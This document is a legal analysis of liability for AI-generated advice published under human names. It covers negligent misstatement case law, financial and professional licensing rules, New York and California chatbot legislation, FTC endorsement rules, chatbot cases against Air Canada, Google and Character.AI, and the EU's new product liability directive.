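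Tennessee courts also follow Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The California Supreme Court used it in *Bily v. Arthur Young* to limit an auditor's liability for careless misstatements to people in a transaction the auditor meant to influence. The rule suits accountants' reports but is a poor fit for CNET's readers, because they were a general audience making private decisions about savings.

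Section 311, which covers physical harm, is a better basis for the hospitalized reader's claim. It applies to anyone who negligently gives false information to another person who reasonably acts on it and is injured. It doesn't require a business transaction, and a person can be careless either in checking the facts or in communicating them. The wellness writer was arguably careless in both. She would answer that *Winter* and the cases it lists protect published writing even when readers are physically harmed.

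### Lending a good name

The best precedent for someone who trusted a name is *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), decided by the California Court of Appeal. Hearst, the publisher of Good Housekeeping, ran advertisements for products and let the sellers use its "Consumers' Guaranty Seal". A woman said she had bought shoes because of the seal, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was severely injured. She alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

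The court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had, in effect, "loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes and was paid for it. The seal implied that someone with some expertise had independently examined them. Buyers would foreseeably rely on that, perhaps more than on the seller's claims, so Hearst had to take ordinary care before granting the seal. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was mere opinion, but the court rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as having superior knowledge.

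The judges rejected strict liability, reasoning that Hearst had at most implied that it examined samples and should not have to pay for one pair that went wrong in the factory. Their ruling only allowed the case to proceed, so nobody had yet proved that the shoes were dangerous. *Winter* cites *Hanberry* in a footnote as an example of a publisher voluntarily taking on a burden, but describes Hearst as having examined the shoes and been held liable for a defective product. Neither claim is quite right, and the difference is useful to readers because, under *Hanberry*, implying an examination that never took place can be enough to make a publisher liable.

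A publisher does not become liable to readers just by running an ordinary advertisement. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the claim against Seventeen and described *Hanberry* as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product it advertised.

A publisher can also face legal claims over its own marketing. The Beardstown Ladies, an investment club in Illinois, published a bestseller whose cover advertised returns well above what the club had earned. Publishers Weekly (2000) reported that a New York court dismissed the readers' lawsuit. But a California appeal court revived a parallel lawsuit, holding that the jacket was commercial speech and had no protection. Readers could make the same argument about an AI-written diet book with "reviewed by leading doctors" on its cover, even if *Winter* protects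 the text inside.

### The same AI text under three names

*A lay writer* is the most likely to owe readers nothing, because she claims no special skill and her article goes to whoever finds it. In the Privy Council's *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, an appeal from Australia, the majority held that a company which was not in the business of giving investment advice, and did not claim the skill to do it, owed only an honest answer. Lords Reid and Morris, who had both sat in *Hedley Byrne*, dissented, and some English judges have since preferred their view. Lord Morris's test would suit the wellness writer's reader better, since a writer can look up a dose without being a pharmacist.

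AI complicates her claim to be an amateur, because a chatbot can give a layperson's article the tone of a clinical handbook, with exact doses in milligrams and confident qualifications. Tone alone probably doesn't amount to claiming expertise, but a title like "certified nutrition coach" might.

Her position changes if a subscriber writes in with a question and she pastes the chatbot's reply into an email. She then knows who will read the answer and what they want it for. In *De la Bere v Pearson* (1908), a newspaper invited readers to write in for financial advice, and one asked for the name of a good stockbroker. The newspaper recommended a bankrupt, who stole the reader's money. The reader sued and won. The court treated the case as a breach of contract, though Lord Devlin later thought it was better regarded as a tort.

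Courts limit the duty for published advice largely because the writer can't know who will use it or why. That reason doesn't apply to someone who collected each customer's details and charged for the answer. Paying customers may also have a contract to sue on. These risks have little to do with whether the text sounds human. Newspapers could answer only so many letters, but a wellness writer with a chatbot can send ten thousand subscribers a personal plan each, based on their age, weight and medication. Such personalized advice is probably where AI exposes people to the most new liability.

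An expert who signs an AI's article claims a skill that the lay writer lacks, so it is more reasonable to rely on her. Under English law that may still not be enough, given what Lord Denning wrote about published works. *Hanberry* offers the injured reader a more promising route. A doctor who signs an AI's text, or lets a website print "medically reviewed by" beside her name, lends it her reputation much as Hearst did, and usually for money. She would then have to take ordinary care over the review she appears to have made. Unlike Hearst, which vouched for somebody else's shoes, the doctor vouches for words, which courts protect more.

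The limit in *Hanberry* also applies here by analogy. Suppose the doctor approves an AI tool after testing some of its answers, and it later recommends a dangerous dose to one customer. She should be responsible for careless testing, but not automatically for every bad answer.

A publishing house that prints an outside author's AI-written manuscript, without knowing how the author produced it, is most like Putnam and has the strongest defence in American law. That defence is weaker if the publisher commissions the text from a model itself, because it is no longer just handling someone else's work. Advertising its checks weakens the defence further. CNET's assurance that staff had fact-checked its explainers was something like a seal of approval, though its readers would still have struggled to recover purely financial losses. A health publisher that made the same promise about doses would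 be at greater risk of liability.

### Why life advice gives readers the weakest claim

Suppose an AI-written column under a human name tells readers to leave an unhappy marriage, stop speaking to their parents or quit a steady job, and a reader does so and regrets it. The law on misstatement mostly covers false information, and this advice is hard to call false because, unlike a drug dose, it usually can't be checked against a correct answer. Reasonable writers could have given the same advice or the opposite.

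Nearly every other factor also weighs against the reader. The column does not refer to the kind of transaction that Lord Bridge and section 552 describe. The harm is usually distress or lost income, not the physical injury that section 311 covers. Causation is difficult to prove because people who leave a marriage generally have other reasons for leaving. Judges would also have to decide what counts as good advice about living, which Sneed wanted them to avoid when he excluded advice on how to live a good life from strict liability.

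A reader has a stronger claim if the column contains a checkable physical instruction, such as fasting for ten days or stopping a prescribed drug. In that case the label "life advice" shouldn't matter, although *Winter* is still an obstacle in the United States. A life coach's paying client also has a stronger claim, because the coach knows the client and the problem. After *Hanberry*, a coach who claims special insight can't simply call the advice an opinion.

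### Does AI weaken the reasons for protecting publishers?

*Winter* rests partly on the fear that liability would silence people with something to teach. That fear seems weaker for a herbal guide that a model wrote in minutes for an invented author, because nobody involved had anything to teach. But readers also benefit from inexpensive and varied information, and the wellness writer can argue that she made the words her own speech by adopting them. Adopting them makes her answerable for the text, but it probably also gives her First Amendment protection.

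The argument about checking has lost more of its force. A publisher that doesn't investigate normally relies on an author who knows the subject, has a reputation to lose and can be sued. With AI-written text there may be no such person. If the publisher has no duty to check and the named author is an invention, the mushroom guide could be published without being read by anyone who understands mushrooms. Sneed's reasons for rejecting a warning don't apply either. A publisher that generated a book knows without investigating that a machine wrote it and that no expert has looked at it, but readers who see a human name will assume otherwise.

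Publishers have decent arguments against a special duty for AI text. It would force courts to decide how much machine drafting is too much, when many writers now use AI for some of their work. It would also be odd to penalize the use of AI rather than carelessness, since a human who makes up a dose is no better. Models have improved a great deal since CNET's experiment, and a current chatbot may well get a dose right more often than a wellness writer working from memory. The worry about unlimited claims for lost money is also just as strong when AI wrote the article.

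The case for change is therefore strongest for a narrow duty. Someone who publishes instructions that could injure a reader, and knows that no competent person has checked them, could reasonably be required to check them or disclose that nobody has. This duty would not affect most writing, and it would apply whether a person or a machine made the error. No court in the cases above has imposed such a duty, and an American court would have to explain why *Winter* did not prevent it from doing so.

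Responsibility is easier to establish when the expert is invented. *Winter* notes that a claim of fraudulent or intentional misrepresentation might have been stronger, but the mushroom pickers hadn't made one. A publisher that credits a chatbot's remedies to an invented doctor knows the credentials are false, so the reader's claim would not depend on a duty to investigate. The reader would still have to prove that they relied on the doctor's name and that this led to the injury.

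## Stricter rules for financial, medical and other licensed advice

Legislators can decide in advance who may give certain kinds of advice and who must check it. A regulator can then act against a person or firm without proving that they owed any reader a duty of care, and sometimes before anyone suffers harm. But fines usually go to the state, and many of these rules give injured readers no right to sue.

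### When a newsletter becomes investment advice

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most people who give investment advice for pay to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. Its definition of an adviser includes people who advise "through publications or writings", which on its own would cover a paid newsletter. But the Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

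The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company and was convicted of taking a client's money, tampering with evidence and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any adviser. He kept selling newsletters that told readers which stocks to buy, sell or hold. One newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC asked a court to stop him.

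All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe. Justice Stevens, writing for five of them, held that Congress meant to regulate personalized advice but not impersonal publishing, because it was wary of licensing the press. He read "bona fide" as "genuine" and applied it to the publication rather than the publisher, so Lowe's crimes didn't count against his newsletters. A genuine publication contains disinterested commentary, unlike the work of a "tout" who promotes a stock. Stevens read "regular" leniently. Lowe had advertised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months, but his newsletters still qualified because nothing suggested that he timed them to market events.

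An ordinary AI-written newsletter probably qualifies for the same exclusion, provided every subscriber gets the same text. Lowe could publish stock tips without registering despite his record, so someone who knows nothing about stocks should be able to publish tips from a chatbot. The publisher can still lose the exclusion if he takes money from the companies the model recommends, because he is then no longer disinterested. If he has a model write a bulletin whenever a share price jumps, he looks more like the "hit and run tipsters" Congress had in mind. Stevens also noted, twice, that nobody had accused Lowe's newsletters of containing false information. A newsletter credited to an invented analyst would contain false information, and the laws against securities fraud apply to its publisher whether or not he has to register.

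A newsletter that a model rewrites for each subscriber is much riskier. The trial court had ordered Lowe to stop advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not contest the ban on his telephone hotline. If a model uses a subscriber's age, savings and holdings to tell her what to sell, the newsletter she receives is an individual letter, even if ten thousand other subscribers get their own versions. The SEC's staff already treats robo-advisers, which use algorithms to build portfolios from clients' questionnaire answers, as advisers under the Act.

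The publisher's best reply is that Stevens described advisers as having "person-to-person relationships" with their clients, and nobody at the newsletter has considered this subscriber individually. This reply isn't strong, because Stevens asked mainly whether the advice fitted a client's particular needs, and he included written advice. A firm that collects her details and charges for the result also invites the kind of trust that worried Congress.

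Slight personalization is harder to classify. Putting a reader's name at the top changes nothing, but a model might also reorder the same ten stock picks for her because she once clicked on an article about oil. Some guidance comes from the SEC's fraud case against an internet stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe, who argued that his advice was impersonal. In 2000 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, relying partly on the SEC's allegation that he had answered individual subscribers' questions by email.

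Even a subscriber who proves that the publisher was an adviser can't use the Investment Advisers Act to sue for her investment losses. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act only lets clients cancel a contract that violates it and recover what they paid for the advice.

### What brokers must check

*Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, states that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI generated them. The content must be fair and balanced and must not contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims. FINRA can discipline a firm for breaking these rules without showing that a customer relied on the text.

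FINRA also requires a human "principal", a qualified supervisor registered with FINRA, to approve much of this text in advance. The requirement applies to retail communications, meaning those sent to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, if they recommend an investment or promote the firm's products. An AI-drafted letter recommending a fund to 5,000 clients therefore needs a principal's approval. The same letter to 20 clients counts as correspondence, which firms can supervise more flexibly. A chatbot's messages can fall into either category. FINRA says that if the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, the firm must also comply with Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule on brokers' recommendations.

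In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the blanket approval requirement, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated text. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which retail communications need approval before use. Firms would have to consider how complex the product is, whether the text appears tailored to an individual, and how qualified the people involved are. These include anyone who "explicitly or implicitly" endorses the content, such as "finfluencers" who give financial tips on social media. Firms would remain fully responsible for what they send. The comment period closed on September 11.

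Gupta, who works on the risks of financial models, argued in *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that once a model drafts ten thousand communications, reviewing any one of them is "theater". He said a firm should instead have to demonstrate control over the system that writes them. This is a good objection to sampling mass output, but it is weaker for a single market letter that goes to everybody, because one competent reader can still easily catch a mistake.

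FINRA's rules bind only its member firms and the people who work with them. The rules don't cover an independent newsletter writer, and they didn't cover CNET.

### Approval before publication in the UK

British law covers more people because it regulates the promotion as well as the adviser. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, only an authorised firm may invite or induce people to invest in the course of business, unless an authorised firm has approved the content. Since February 2024, most firms have needed specific permission to approve promotions for outsiders. Breaching section 21 is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

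An AI-written post that urges followers to open a trading account, with a link that earns commission for the person posting it, is almost certainly a financial promotion, whereas an explainer on how interest works is not. The offence is communicating the promotion, so it does not matter who wrote it.

Under the Act, a customer who signs an investment agreement because of an unlawful promotion can normally get the money back, with compensation for losses, unless a court decides that enforcing the agreement would be fair. The claim will usually be against the company that sold the investment. This is a far better route than suing for negligent misstatement, because the customer doesn't have to establish the special relationship that *Hedley Byrne* and *Caparo* require.

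Newspapers have an exemption that resembles the one in *Lowe*, but it applies only if "a person acting in the capacity of a journalist" devised the content. An editor who chooses the subject, prompts the model and reworks its draft can plausibly say she devised the article, but this will be much harder for the operator of a site that publishes stock tips without anyone reading them first.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the rule, has concentrated on social media. In May 2024 it charged nine people, several of them reality television personalities, in connection with an unauthorised foreign-exchange trading scheme promoted on Instagram. In June 2025, during a joint operation with regulators abroad, it announced three arrests, seven cease-and-desist letters and 50 warning alerts. These cases were not about AI, but the same rule applies to a person who posts a chatbot's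 investment pitch. Claims against platforms are a separate matter. In the United States, the dispute over investment adverts allegedly written with Meta's AI tools is about whether internet immunity protects the company.

### Who practises without a licence

In New York it is a crime to practise medicine without a licence or to use a doctor's title falsely, and another statute bars unlicensed people from giving legal advice as a service. A chatbot can't hold a licence or commit a crime, so if an unlicensed person publishes its answers, a court has to decide whether that person, or a company, was practising medicine or law.

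Publishing advice to the general public does not usually count as practising a profession. In 1967 New York's highest court held that Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, did not practise law by publishing *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestselling book of legal forms and instructions. Dacey had no personal relationship with his readers and did not advise any of them on their own affairs. Justice White used similar reasoning in *Lowe*, where he and two other justices would have decided the case on free speech grounds. He thought a person practises a profession when she takes on a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client.

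The wellness writer therefore needs no licence to publish her article, even though the dose is wrong, but she may need one to advise individual subscribers in her replies. Steve Cooksey, a North Carolina blogger with diabetes, recommended a low-carbohydrate diet on his website and answered readers' questions. The state's dietetics board told him that he needed a licence to give individual dietary advice. He sued, and in 2013 a federal appeals court allowed his free speech claim to proceed. The board later loosened its guidelines. Licensing boards can evidently restrict individual advice too aggressively, and American courts have become more willing to treat such advice as protected speech.

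Licensing rules can apply to software too. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced legal documents from a user's answers, was practising law without a licence. The judge attributed the practice to the company, not to the program or its user. The state legislature quickly exempted software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside.

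If a writer pastes a chatbot's diagnosis into an email to a subscriber, she is the more obvious defendant because she chose to give this person this advice. That choice could also help the subscriber's negligence claim. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not in itself evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly. The legislature later changed that rule, and under current New York law, if someone injures a patient while practising medicine without a licence, the lack of a licence is enough to support a finding of negligence unless the defendant rebuts it. But the patient must first show that the defendant was practising medicine, and suggesting a daily supplement to a healthy adult may not count.

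### New York's bill on chatbot advice

New York's Senate Bill S7263, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, would have moved responsibility from the person who passes on an answer to the company that runs the chatbot. The original text, the New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), applied to "proprietors", meaning anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot that interacts with users. It would have barred them from letting the chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill covered law, medicine, engineering, architecture and several other professions.

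Under the bill, anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and for legal fees too if the violation was willful. The proprietor could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The effect of a "not financial advice" label, by contrast, depends mostly on general rules about reliance and contract. Because the bill gave the right to sue to "a person" and not only to a user, the reader hospitalized by the supplement article could have tried suing the company behind the chatbot. The bill would not have applied to the writer, because she was not a proprietor.

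Developers that license their chatbot technology to a proprietor were exempt. If a pharmacy chain put a licensed model on its website, the chain, not the model's developer, would be responsible for bad advice. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, criticized this exemption in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), because the developer often controls the training and safeguards that shape the answers. He cited ChatGPT as an exempt product, which looks wrong for the version OpenAI operates itself. His broader point is sound, though a deployer could try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract.

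Roberts's main complaint was that the bill was about impersonation but did not require it, so a chatbot's proprietor could be taken to court even if the chatbot openly said it was not a lawyer. He also pointed out that the bill left "permit" undefined and relied on a law-practice statute written for "any natural person", so judges would have to imagine the chatbot as a human. He expected companies to switch off legal help, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

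The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) said the bill would impose strict liability for "honest conduct" and warned that it might apply to a doctor who used AI to draft clinical notes. A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but wanted lawmakers to start with the professions where mistakes are most dangerous.

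Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, answered that users could still get general advice as long as the chatbot did not present it as coming from a licensed professional. The critics read the bill more accurately, because its original text contained no such condition.

StateScoop reported a 6–0 committee vote on the bill in February 2026, and the Senate amended it on May 26. The new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), prohibited operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional, but protected operators whose users had deliberately evaded the safeguards. It kept the exemption for developers and the rule against relying on an AI notice.

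Only the attorney general could enforce the amended bill, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The title still included "liability for damages", and a court could order "other remedies" it thought appropriate, but an injured person could no longer sue under the bill. The amendment met the strongest objection to the bill but also removed the provision most useful to people who had been harmed.

The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists no floor vote. The bill had stalled in the same committee a year earlier. In August, Gonzalez introduced a successor, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which adds teachers but otherwise keeps the amended approach, including letting only the attorney general enforce it.

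New York enacted a chatbot law in October, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), but it concerns children's use of companion chatbots. The FAIR News Act, a separate bill, is more relevant to human bylines because it would require news organizations to disclose their use of generative AI in reporting and writing. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) reported that both houses had passed the bill, which still needed the governor's signature at the time.

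### False claims to a licence or to experience

California had already enacted a narrower rule for health care. AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using terms that falsely imply a licensed human is providing the advice. It covers both advertising and what the product does, so a wellness app can't introduce its chatbot as "Dr. Anna". Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards enforce the law.

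Unlike S7263, AB 489 has no exemption for developers that license their technology, though a developer could still argue that the deployer alone chose the name. The law does not require a disclaimer or prevent a chatbot from discussing health. It is also not aimed at a writer who copies an answer into an article, though California's older rules on professional titles already apply to her if she calls herself a doctor. Nevada and Illinois have gone further for mental health by restricting the use of AI to provide therapy.

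The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices false expertise in advertising whether or not the speaker needs a licence. Under its Endorsement Guides, a person presented as an expert must have the relevant expertise and must have used it to evaluate the product. An invented herbalist who recommends a tincture meets neither requirement, and a real doctor who lends her name to an AI-written endorsement without examining the product fails the second. The Guides are not binding rules, so the FTC has to prove in each case that the advert was deceptive.

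Since October 2024, a binding FTC rule has also prohibited fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including those attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product. Suppose the wellness writer sells the supplement and publishes, under her own name, a chatbot's line that "after six weeks I slept better than I had in years". If she never took it, the testimonial is fake even though the byline is real. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation and can ask a court to order refunds for buyers.

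The FTC has been less willing to pursue the companies that supply the writing tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce false reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering that feature. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation. Two commissioners had opposed the original case, arguing that a company does not deceive people just by supplying a tool that could be misused.

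Readers can't sue under the FTC's rules, but many states have consumer protection laws that let buyers sue over similar deception. The amount they recover may be modest. Under California's unfair competition law, someone who bought a handbook credited to an invented doctor could recover the price of the book but not a hospital bill.

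## When the AI company answers for the text

A wellness writer may have little money and no insurance, so an injured reader would also like to reach the companies behind the chatbot. The reader can argue that the answer was the company's own statement, that the chatbot was a defective product, or that the company designed or tested it carelessly. Courts have accepted versions of these arguments, or at least refused to throw them out, in cases about people who dealt with an AI directly or whom its output named. No human author stood between the company and the injured person in any of those cases. (American companies may also claim immunity under Section 230, which is a separate defence.)

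### The answer as the company's own statement

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and a page it linked to gave the correct rule, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights, and the airline refused the refund.

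In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

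The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered a weak defence. It relied on contract terms it never produced and gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved generative AI. Still, Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss, which courts often refuse to compensate. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and its customer.

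Republishing the company's answer takes it out of that relationship. Suppose a travel blogger had copied the airline chatbot's answer into an article under her own name, and a reader had booked a flight because of it. The airline is responsible for its own website, but the blog is not part of it. The reader could argue that he was an airline customer relying on the airline's information, but the airline would answer that it had told him nothing and that its own site was the obvious place to check.

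In May 2026 a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result. The chatbot of a cosmetic practice run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. The practice argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot, that it had learned only from accurate text on the website, and that it worked autonomously. The judges still held the practice responsible because it had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, the practice had stopped the wrong answers by adding an instruction and a word filter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The Hamm ruling also suggests that a deployer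 can't avoid responsibility by blaming its technology supplier.

The ruling with the most detailed reasoning on this point comes from LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, and concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summaries shown for searches that combined one of their names with the German word for a scam. The summaries answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and ties to firms with which the publishers had no connection. On May 28 the court ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

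German courts had long required search engines to act only after someone told them about an obvious violation of rights. The Munich judges did not apply this rule to Google's AI summaries, because the summaries answered the question in their own words and even advised users what to do. Above all, the summaries contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source listed never mentioned the publishers. The judges accepted that people need search engines to use the internet, but said they can manage without AI summaries. Google objected that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that someone who makes a false statement is not excused just because further research could disprove it.

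Four days later a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search engine's own commercial communication, because users understand that they condense other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). That case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't conflict directly. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, groups the Munich and Hamm rulings with two others, from Frankfurt and Hamburg, and sees "convergence". This seems premature, since he doesn't discuss the Berlin ruling, and the Frankfurt claimant lost because the summary turned out not to be false, as PPC Land notes. Google said on June 12 that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false* (2026), and no appeal decision had emerged by early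 December. The Hamm judges have allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may do more to settle the question.

The Munich ruling helps an injured reader less than the headlines suggest. The publishers wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding anyone at fault, but compensation under ordinary German tort law requires fault.

Much of the Munich judges' reasoning also doesn't apply to text with a byline. They considered how the text would look to its readers, and readers of a signed article see it as the writer's statement. They worried that the publishers would have nobody else to sue over claims that existed only in the summary, whereas the hospitalized reader can sue the writer. Their point about Google's control over its algorithms still applies, because a chatbot company has the same control over its model. But the judges left open whether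 a company's duty to check its AI's statements begins only after a complaint, and a chatbot company would normally hear about a dangerous dose in a newsletter only after the injury.

### The chatbot as a defective product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which she said had contributed to the underlying technology. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, proceed in May 2025.

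Conway drew a line similar to the one in *Winter*, the mushroom case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression within it. Garcia could therefore pursue claims such as the app's failure to check users' ages. Conway declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let Garcia pursue the claim that Google had made a component of the product, which is relevant to any developer that licenses a model to another company.

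The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A California family made similar claims about ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which they filed in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. In both cases, the boy had used the chatbot himself.

A product claim doesn't fail just because the reader of the supplement article never used the chatbot. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed people to sue over a defect that had made an oncoming car swerve into theirs, though they had neither bought nor driven the defective car. The court thought bystanders deserved at least as much protection as buyers because buyers, unlike bystanders, can inspect what they buy.

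The harder problem is that the reader saw only the words. Garcia could point to features of the app that shaped how her son used it and for how long. The reader's complaint is that a number was wrong, which sounds like a complaint about ideas and expression, and Conway kept such complaints out of product liability.

A careful lawyer might argue that the defect lies in the chatbot's design, not in any one answer, because it was built to give exact doses without looking them up in a reliable source. In many states she would also have to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have prevented the injury, such as making the chatbot consult a dosing database or decline the question. Some judges would accept this as a design claim, but others would say it is really a complaint about words, especially since a person chose those words and printed them.

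### Careless design or testing

A negligence claim avoids the argument over what counts as a product. Conway allowed Garcia's negligence claim as well, reasoning that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk of harm. In the UK, the Legal Statement on AI also takes the view that a developer may sometimes owe a duty of care.

If the company owed a duty, the reader must still show how it was careless. A single wrong answer doesn't prove much, because the company will say that its error rate on dosing questions is low and falling. The reader needs evidence about the system, for example that the company never tested supplement doses, that it released the model despite bad test results, or that users had reported the same error for months. That evidence is in the company's files, so the reader would usually have to get past a motion to dismiss before seeing any of it.

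In case their main reasoning was wrong, the Hamm judges also considered whether the practice had taken enough care. They thought it should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the chatbot to invent an answer. The fix was easy, and courts demand particular care in health matters. This reasoning helps the reader because people obviously ask chatbots about doses. It helps less against the developer of a general-purpose model, which has to deal with questions on every subject, than against a clinic whose patients tend to ask the same few things. An app that specializes in supplements would be closer to the clinic.

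The Hamm judges used the practice's later repairs to show that it could have prevented the error. In a US federal court, a reader who sues can't use a later fix to prove negligence or a defect under the Federal Rules of Evidence, but may use it to rebut a company's claim that no fix was possible. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that they will be used as evidence.

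Developers and deployers can be careless in different ways. If the model normally adds a warning when it gives a dose, but the deployer's instructions turned that off, the reader has a better case against the deployer. If the model gave the same wrong dose in every product that used it, the developer is the more natural one to sue, though a deployer that sells health advice should probably have run some tests.

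A human republisher also makes the case harder to prove. The reader must show that a particular model produced the dose, but has only the article. Asking the chatbot again is weak evidence, because it may answer differently and the company may have replaced the model since. The log of the original conversation would settle the matter, but the writer or the deployer has it. The writer might want to produce the log to share the blame, but if it shows a warning that she deleted, she has a reason to get rid of it.

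### The EU's new product rules

European law will soon make claims like this easier in several ways. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the product liability directive of 1985. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that first reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A chatbot from 2025 could come under the new rules after an update that made it riskier and changed its purpose or performance in a way its maker had not foreseen.

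The EU directive's definition of a product includes software. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the directive, this covers AI systems that people use over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. A deployer that puts its own brand on a licensed chatbot also counts as a manufacturer, and the chatbot's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

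People can claim for death, injury, harm to property or loss of data, whether or not they bought or used the product. This covers the hospitalized reader but excludes purely financial loss, such as that of a saver who trusted a wrong interest figure. Someone who followed bad life advice would need a medically recognised psychological injury, not just regret or distress.

The basic test for a defect is the same as under the old directive. The reader has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, once the reader shows that it is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and claimants need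 not explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rules apply to defendants, however. If the reader sues the chatbot company alone and the only copy of the conversation is on the writer's laptop, national procedural law determines whether the writer has to hand it over.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Chatbot makers will struggle to use that defence when the defect is a tendency to state false information confidently, because they warn users about it. A company also cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

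Under Article 13(1), a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the company's liability to the injured person. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. The wellness writer is also a third party, so if a defect in the chatbot and her decision to publish caused the injury together, the company can't pay less because of her. It can pay less, or nothing, if the reader's own carelessness contributed.

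### Is the copied text software or information?

All of this applies only if a defective product injured the reader, and the recitals state that information is not a product. They exclude "the content of digital files, such as media files or e-books". The directive therefore does not cover a supplement dose in an e-book, just as the old directive did not cover the horseradish remedy in *Krone*. The same dose displayed by a chatbot comes from software, which the directive does cover. The directive does not expressly address text that a chatbot generates and someone then publishes in an e-book.

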